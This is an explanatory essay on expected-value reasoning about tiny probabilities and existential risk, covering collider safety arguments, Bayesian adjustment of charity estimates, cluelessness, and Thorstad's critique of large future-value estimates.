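A rough number is most useful when every plausible input leads to the same conclusion. Alexander gives an example from 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, which estimated that an average doctor adds about four years of healthy life for each year of work. If she gave a tenth of a $150,000 salary to very effective charities, the money would add about 300 years. The estimate for her medical work is uncertain and could easily be ten times too low, but it would have to be 75 times too low for that work to do as much good as her donations.

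A single figure can hide the fact that the verdict changes within the range of believable probabilities. A 2025 position paper by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch lists false precision among the weaknesses of longtermism and accuses it of mimicking the rigour of mathematics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes how this can happen in government, with experts expressing vague fears as exact-looking numbers that policymakers then translate back into vague fears. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

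Rough numbers show why a forecaster's record can't confirm that a very small probability has the right order of magnitude. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So a good record on ordinary questions cannot show whether someone's 1 per cent for extinction should have been one in a million. The first rule also gives forecasters a reason to give higher probabilities when they are unsure, because the penalty for giving zero to something that then happens is infinite.

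Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, makes it even harder to know how much to trust an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future forecasters may start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament, which would bring their answers closer together without any new evidence. Ord's table could have the same effect on its readers. His estimates roughly match a 2008 survey by the Oxford institute where he worked, but it is hard to say how independent the two are.

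People can also choose numbers to fit a conclusion. Alexander accuses Matthews of this, but someone who favors work on extinction risk can do it just as easily. Changing one input, from 10¹⁶ future lives to 10⁵², raises the result by 36 orders of magnitude. With margins that wide, even a large mistake may not affect the conclusion. Bostrom's still held even though a misprint in his second multiplication made the result ten billion times too small.

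Calculating the break-even point before reading an applicant's estimate gives some protection, because a foundation that has already settled on 4 × 10⁻⁸ can't quietly move the threshold afterwards. It can also ask someone who doubts the project to estimate the risk reduction, and see whether the grant still meets the threshold.

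## Three ways a very small estimate can be wrong

A foundation that has worked out its break-even point still has to decide whether to believe an estimate above it. When experts put a danger at one in a billion, the chance that they have made a mistake may matter far more than the one-in-a-billion chance they calculated. When a charity claims to do a thousand times as much good as its rivals, most of the claimed difference may be due to error. A project meant to reduce a risk may increase it instead.

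### When the safety analysis has a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A, and read the vertical bar as "given". The probability that a reader should use is:

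P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Further work that lowered the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the result.

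If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Flaws are more common than that, because many don't require a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though patients' lives depend on calculating it correctly.

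An estimate can also be wrong because the model or theory behind it is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

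An unknown error could make most estimates too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ can be too high by at most 10⁻⁹ and too low by far more. Allowing for such errors therefore tends to raise very small probabilities. The same reasoning lowers extremely high probabilities and hardly affects middling ones. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw can't move an estimate of 10 per cent by even a tenth of a percentage point.

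Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own work. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability in the example is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Particle colliders

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared it might produce a strangelet. This is a hypothetical clump of matter that could, on pessimistic assumptions, convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

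Brookhaven's safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concludes that theory alone is enough to rule out the danger. It also cites cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used evidence from the stars to derive what they call a "safe and stringent upper bound" on the risk, which was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's planned ten years.

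The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replies that a bound of this size is not reassuring by itself. With six billion people alive, it allows for as many as 120 deaths in expectation:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Kent doubts that any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven study did worse by describing a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version dropped the phrase after Kent criticised it, but its most cautious bound, 10⁻⁵, still allows for 60,000 expected deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

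Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. The bounds are high because the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. If the risk had been equal to the bound, the Moon would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

To work out how low a bound would have to be, Kent starts from a British rule for nuclear waste, under which the risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting 10¹⁷ future lives as well lowers it to 10⁻²². No argument about particle physics is reliable enough to establish such a low bound by itself. Kent had already warned in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a 10⁻⁶ chance of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to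 rule out a global catastrophe.

The bound from the stars also depends on an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent, which is 150,000 times the ten-year bound. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning from cosmic rays. Even if such disasters were common, anyone left to consider the evidence would live on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

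This example supports Ord and colleagues on how often experts miss flaws, but it also shows the weak point in their method. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the gap, they got a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier one. An argument for safety can be flawed even though its conclusion is true. The crucial quantity is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which retraction rates don't measure.

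Whether the risk from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN is acceptable depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The collider is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 per cent, and they think it would be bold to assume this without an argument. But if that chance is one in a million, the expected death toll is less than one.

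The LHC's defenders did offer more than one argument. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays have already performed the equivalent of a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth. But cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles, which might fly straight through the planet, while a collider could produce slow ones that stay, so they add further arguments. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped billions like it without harm. If such black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped them and been destroyed, yet those stars still exist.

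Independent layers of argument help because all of them must fail before the danger becomes real. They also allow a conclusion to stand when people change their minds about one layer. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how CERN's 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating. A leading physicist then began to question the theory of evaporation, and the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays but still concluded that the collider was safe.

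Layers of argument still can't justify an arbitrarily small estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 review, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. To be that confident about the disaster itself, a listener would have to think that the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, was also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has a track record that could support that.

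In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that during the dispute colleagues strongly resisted the point that a risk should count in proportion to its impact as well as its probability. He thinks they would find it harder to resist today. But he now also warns that many minute probabilities with enormous stakes can overwhelm sensible decisions. Before anyone acts on the product of such a probability and its impact, he wants limits on both, and a search for other hypotheses whose products are as large or larger.

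Kent then uses the same multiplication to support research. He has a 1 per cent credence that physics beyond quantum theory will make computers much more powerful in the medium term, with large effects on AI. He argues that even if his credences were a thousand times too high, the product of probability and impact would still be large enough to justify research programmes, unless concerns about very small probabilities require scaling down the impact. Anyone with a favourite project can make a similar case, so funders need a way to handle claims of large benefits.

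### When a claimed benefit is mostly error

A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate corrected for this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect scores then gets 3.97, while one with 200 scores averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that donors should begin with a prior, which is a view of how much good similar actions usually do. They should let an estimate of a charity's value change that prior only as far as the estimate is reliable. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

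Let *v* be the true value of an action, measured from that of an average one, so that the prior is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero. Its standard deviation, *s*ₚ, is the typical distance of an action from the average. An estimate *X* equals *v* plus an error, which follows another bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*ₑ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, and the most probable *v* is the one that makes this sum smallest:

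*v*² ÷ *s*ₚ² + (*X* − *v*)² ÷ *s*ₑ²

The first term penalises values far from the average, and the second penalises values far from the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives *v* ÷ *s*ₚ² = (*X* − *v*) ÷ *s*ₑ², and so:

*v* = *X* × *s*ₚ² ÷ (*s*ₚ² + *s*ₑ²)

The combined curve is also a bell curve, so its most probable value is also its expected value. If the error is as large as the spread of the prior, the correction halves the claimed value.

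Karnofsky's result that, beyond a certain point, a bigger claim should count for less depends on a further assumption, that wilder claims are less reliable. Suppose an estimate of *X* is so rough that the truth could easily be zero or 2*X*, so that *s*ₑ = *X*. With *s*ₚ = 1, the corrected value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001. By this reasoning, a stranger who threatens to harm a hundred people unless he gets $10 deserves less attention than one who threatens to harm a single person.

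The result depends heavily on the bell curve. The last column of this table uses a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Here a typical action is worth 1, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the estimate is also uncertain by a factor of ten:

| Claimed value | Normal prior, error of 1 | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Log-normal prior, error of a factor of ten |
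|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 32 |

In the last two columns the error grows in proportion to the claim, yet under the log-normal prior a larger claim still produces a higher adjusted value. If an action is claimed to be worth 1,000, either it is exceptional or the estimate is badly wrong. Under the normal prior, the chance that an action is worth even 10 is less than one in 10²³, so error is always the better explanation. Under the log-normal prior, about one action in 740 is worth 1,000 or more, so the action may be exceptional. Statisticians call such priors heavy-tailed. The figures in the last column are medians, and the averages are nearly four times higher.

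The evidence favours heavy tails. *On priors* argues for a log-normal distribution or the even heavier-tailed Pareto distribution, because most interventions do little per dollar and a few do a great deal. The eradication of smallpox would be practically impossible under the normal prior. Critics also noticed that the normal prior implies humanity has no long and prosperous future to protect, because some ways of protecting such a future would be enormously valuable, and under this prior almost nothing is that valuable.

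In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Ord accepted the general method, noting that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he rejected the normal and log-normal priors for cases like Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky criticised Ord's habit of allowing a 90 per cent chance that an argument is wrong and then multiplying the claimed figure by the remaining 10 per cent. If the claim is a billion times too large, the result is still a hundred million times too large. This criticism is right for claims about value, which have no upper limit, but it is less damaging to the collider argument, where the 10 per cent multiplies a probability of one in a million.

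Even people who agree on the shape of the prior may disagree on its width. David Barry, another commenter, started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that 95 per cent of charities working on the disease do worse. If the middle 95 per cent of these charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one order of magnitude, a typical charity saves a life for $260.

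The method can still help with extinction risk. Purely for illustration, suppose Tarsney's figure of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar is the centre of a log-normal prior, and Todd's 10⁻¹³ is an equally uncertain new estimate. The corrected figure is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A $1 million grant then lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻⁹. That reduction is about 20 times too small for the grant to do more good than public health spending if only people alive today count, but about 70,000 times larger than it needs to be if 10¹⁶ future lives count.

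Replying to a critical post, *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky agreed with its title that the correction does not rule out work to prevent extinction. He wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a giving opportunity nor shows that it is a good one.

### Limiting the weight of one argument

Karnofsky doubts that donors can write down their priors accurately and prefers a less formal safeguard. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways to decide. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each number in it and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of any uncertain one. A cluster thinker therefore gives a shaky argument that one cause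 is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help humanity settle space. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for hidden costs and once for poor management. She cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, for speculative inputs, organisational weakness, sceptical experts and the poor record of similar charities. Together, these cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by 4. The space charity still scores higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker would count that higher score as one weak point in the space charity's favour and choose the vaccines, which do better by every measure she trusts.

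A long chain of reasoning can also be badly wrong because of one mistaken step. If someone gives ten necessary steps a probability of 50 to 80 per cent each, and one of them should have been 10⁻⁵, the final estimate is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky gives the example of a drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Discounting that conclusion for drunkenness gives little protection, because the person is still drunk when choosing the discount, so a firm limit on what one strange argument can justify is safer.

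The limit also holds back strange arguments that are correct. Matthews dismissed AI in 2015 partly because mainstream institutions were ignoring it, which is the sort of outside evidence that cluster thinkers trust. Karnofsky admits that he too at first resisted some ideas he later considered extremely important, including other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking to find and examine ideas, but he keeps cluster thinking for the final choice.

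It is also unclear how to set the limit. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), an attempt to formalise cluster thinking, compares medians because heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high averages. People who rank options by expected value would object that options should be compared by their averages, even when a few extreme possibilities account for most of the average. So cluster thinking is partly a way to correct errors and partly a departure from maximising expected value.

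### When the sign is unknown

Shrinking an estimate makes a project look less valuable but not harmful. With a prior centred on zero, Karnofsky's formula multiplies the estimate by a positive number, so a positive estimate stays positive. Whether the project does more good than harm needs a separate check.

Sometimes the unknown effects cancel. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't lead to the end of the world, but Ord and colleagues point out that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect large benefits, others to expect large harms, and no good way to weigh them. Assuming that they cancel would then be arbitrary.

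Work on AI safety may be such a case. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about dangerous AI. Safety researchers there and at DeepMind then helped develop a method for training a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, based on their comparisons of its answers. The method was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI, largely over safety, and founded Anthropic, which joined the race to build more powerful systems.

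Perhaps all this brought dangerous AI closer and left less time to prepare. The defence is that other companies would have built chatbots anyway, and that people worried about the risks now have influence over some of the most capable systems. Without them, the race might have been more careless. Both views are plausible, and we can't know which is right because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

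One proposal is that a donor should express such doubt as an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a project will either raise or lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, and her credence that it will lower the risk ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.6, the project lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻⁹ on average. At 0.4, it raises the risk by the same amount. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected result ranges from 20 million lives saved to 20 million lost.

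A larger future doesn't resolve uncertainty about whether an action reduces or increases existential risk. If a thousand times as many lives are at stake, the possible benefit and the possible harm both grow a thousandfold. The break-even test works only when the estimated effect is clearly a reduction in risk.

Mogensen considers a permissive rule for such cases: an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. He argues that a donor who follows this rule and counts all long-run effects may have no reason to prefer a leading malaria charity to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Cluelessness therefore gives the donor no reason to switch from reducing extinction risk to funding malaria nets, unless the donor also ignores the nets' distant effects.

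The philosopher Adam Elga argues that credences should be sharp, meaning single numbers. He imagines someone who is offered two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to turn both down. Someone with a sharp credence always accepts at least one, because bet A has a positive expected value if her credence is below 0.6, and bet B does if it is above 0.4. But if her credence covers everything from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, so the permissive rule lets her refuse the first and then the second.

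Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that she should judge the two decisions together. Elga answers that bet A is no longer available by the time she considers bet B. She then has the same evidence and possible winnings as someone who was never offered A, so it is odd if only one of them has to accept B.

Elga shows that the permissive rule has a real drawback, but his argument gives the donor little help. Her project saves two million lives in expectation if she sets her credence at 0.51, and loses two million if she sets it at 0.49. If she has no evidence that favours one figure over the other, a sharp credence only hides how arbitrary the choice is. She may do better to pay for research into whether the project helps, or to choose a project whose harms she could notice and stop.

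The same doubt can apply to the value of the future. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) asks whether anyone can know that the distant future will contain more good than bad. The usual calculations assume good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years, while political and economic experts predict little better than chance after about five years. Kruus finds that if people are entirely ignorant of the future's value, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. Poor forecasting shows that the range of possible futures is wide, but the claim of complete ignorance also needs the premise that good and bad futures are equally likely, which poor forecasting doesn't show.

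### Which correction applies

The warning about flawed arguments applies when someone offers a tiny probability as proof of safety. It matters little for most estimates of the risk from AI, which are, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, "very far from tiny". The warning would matter if an AI company claimed that its new system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes a probability used within a developer's argument for releasing a system from the probability that the argument is right.

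It is right to shrink an estimate of benefit that stands out among many rough ones. A donor who compares a hundred projects and picks the highest figure has probably picked one with a large error in its favour. She needs to shrink that figure less if several independent methods give a similar answer.

The collider argument is a poor defense of small chances of doing good. It holds that no one can be sure a disaster has a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁷. A probability can't fall below zero, so if an estimate of a tiny one is wrong, the true value is usually higher. A donation's effect on the risk is also uncertain, but a risk *reduction* can be negative, so the donation may be more useful than its estimate suggests, or it may be harmful.

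Some kinds of work carry much less risk of harm than others. A telescope that searches for asteroids does not make an impact more likely, whereas a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens to prevent a pandemic could start one by accident. A donor considering the laboratory should estimate the chance of a leak before working out how many future lives the research might save.

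## How much would be lost if humanity ended this century

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and Tarsney's of 10¹⁷ are both based on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, it will last for another billion years. Thorstad argues that this assumption inflates the estimates enormously. People who survive the dangers of this century will also have to survive those of every later century. If each century is as dangerous as many worried people think this one is, humanity has a short future whatever anyone does now, and there are far fewer lives to save.

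### A future with constant risk

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

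*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life in expectation, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which add up to *v* ÷ *r*. So the action is worth:

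*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*, because a higher *r* means more danger to remove but less expected time for the survivors. Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* points out the odd consequence that halving the risk from 20 per cent to 10 is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 per cent to 1. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

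An absolute reduction of *d* is worth *d* × *v* ÷ *r*. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk is 20 per cent, Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is worth:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.2 = 500

That is 500 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. With his steady population of one billion, it would be 50. With ten billion people, the risk would have to be one in a million per century for the figure to reach 100 million.

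In this model, the higher the risk, the less each percentage point of reduction is worth. A given absolute reduction is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century as when it is 20 per cent. People who want more work on preventing extinction usually stress how great the danger is, which weakens their case in this model. They can fairly reply that a large risk may be easier to reduce, since cutting a risk from 20 to 19 per cent could cost much less than cutting one from 1 per cent to zero.

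Under this model, some work on extinction can still be very valuable. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives, but if the risk is 20 per cent, that requires a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, which is 200,000 times as large as Bostrom's. The foundation with $1 million could save 286 people through public health, and whether it should work on extinction instead now depends heavily on whose estimate it believes of how far the money would reduce the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, Todd's estimate gives 5,000 lives and Tarsney's gives two.

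Perhaps later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in present centuries of human life:

| Value of the *N*th century from now | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *N* times today's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
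| *N*² times today's | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| *N*³ times today's | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Growth raises the value of survival at every level of risk, but far more when the risk is low. At 20 per cent, humanity is unlikely to survive until the later, more valuable centuries.

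Reducing the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, permanently removing a tenth of it is worth about five-ninths of a century, and permanently removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad traces the larger published estimates to three mistakes: confusing cumulative risk with the risk in a single period, ignoring background risk, and neglecting how populations change.

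Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. Bostrom assumes that his 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves that share of all the lives in the next billion years, so it must be a reduction in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). People who put today's risk at 10 or 20 per cent would need it to fall by a factor of around 100,000. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's claim is badly misleading, though not strictly false, because a change that sounds tiny may be enormous.

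This criticism depends on the risk being constant. A reader of Thorstad's blog suggested splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the overall chance by 10⁻⁸ then only requires raising the chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. Thorstad answered that anyone who expects the risk to fall like this needs to argue for it, since the risk is usually blamed on technology, which keeps advancing.

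Background risk is the danger from everything that a project leaves alone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that if engineered disease didn't end humanity, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But a world saved from a pandemic could still succumb to AI or nuclear war. Thorstad puts a total risk of 20 per cent per century into their model and supposes that their $250 billion programme lowers the risk from disease only in this century:

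| Source of the baseline risk | Original cost per year of life | Thorstad's cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Past wars and terrorist attacks | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities add a year of life for about $100, which is now cheaper than the programme in every row. If the total risk is 1 per cent instead, the programme is again cheaper than the charities on the survey's figures, at $50 or less per year of life, but it still costs at least $1,800 on the other two methods.

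The third mistake is to treat the number of people the Earth or the galaxy could support as the number who will live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the figure is well below two in most rich countries. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projection Thorstad reports, assume that fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

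The total is so small because each generation would be about four-fifths the size of the one before, so all future generations together would be only about five times the size of the first. William MacAskill pictured the future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. Under this projection there would be only two or three. With 30 billion lives at stake, Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth 300 lives.

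Thorstad considers two reasons why fertility might recover. Groups that have many children could eventually make up most of the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and children don't reliably copy the size of their parents' families. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline.

These are good reasons not to count on a recovery, but much weaker reasons to rule one out over the two thousand years the projection covers. If fertility ever returned to replacement level and stayed there, the population would stop shrinking and the sum would have no natural limit. Nobody knows whether present behaviour will last for ever, as the projection assumes.

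Population also matters in estimates that assume humanity will settle space. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models a civilisation that expands in all directions. If it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, spending a million dollars on survival is better than a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad objects that settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet until it filled up. If they take a thousand years to fill each planet and then travel five light-years to the next, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent per century for the spending to be better.

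If Thorstad is right about population, raising birth rates could matter as much as preventing extinction to people who care about the size of the future. They might also care more about digital minds designed to multiply than about human survival, because a population of such minds might be much larger. Thorstad leaves readers to judge this implication.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations enter a dangerous period after they invent powerful technology, and that those that learn to control it become safe. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to reconcile the claim that risk is high today with the claim that reducing it is enormously valuable.

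Suppose the danger lasts for *N* centuries, counting this one, and that the risk then falls from *r* to a much smaller *s*. People who survive this century still have to get through the other *N* − 1 dangerous ones before they reach safety. Nearly all the value of reducing this century's risk by *d* is then:

*d* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

If the danger lasts two centuries at 20 per cent each, and the risk afterwards is one in a million, Bostrom's reduction is worth 10⁻⁸ × 0.8 × 10¹⁶, or 80 million lives. That is almost as many as he claimed. But both conditions are needed. The next table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's 20 per cent risk:

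| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* explains why reducing existential risk now is almost worthless if the danger will last a long time. A person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, has good reason to spend money on protection. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

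Sagan and Ord expect humanity to grow wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues as a group, such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk by a factor of thousands. Unity, for example, would make decision-makers care about everyone instead of one nation. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their decision-makers care about by less than seven.

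Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument. As societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their income on safety. In his economic model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under a range of assumptions, a society that divides its resources optimally between the two drives the risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

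Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that consumption creates the risk. People worried about AI and engineered disease blame new technology, and safety research can also produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Real societies also don't divide their resources in the best way. Every country would like others to pay for the world's safety, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born yet, so they can't vote for it.

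Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. A few colonists on Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence. Settlements around different stars would be better protected, but they are probably thousands of years away.

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the danger, saying that this argument needs more space than one paper allows. The gap is serious because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a one-time risk rather than one that recurs each century, because either nobody can build it or humanity goes through the transition once and survives or doesn't.

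That is a good reason to reject a constant 20 per cent risk, but it isn't enough to make the expected future long. Without AI's one in ten, Ord's total still leaves a risk of roughly 7 per cent per century, and at that rate the expected future is worth only 14 centuries. The reply therefore also depends on its second suggestion, that a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other dangers, which it would have to keep doing for millions of years.

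### Does survival only postpone the end?

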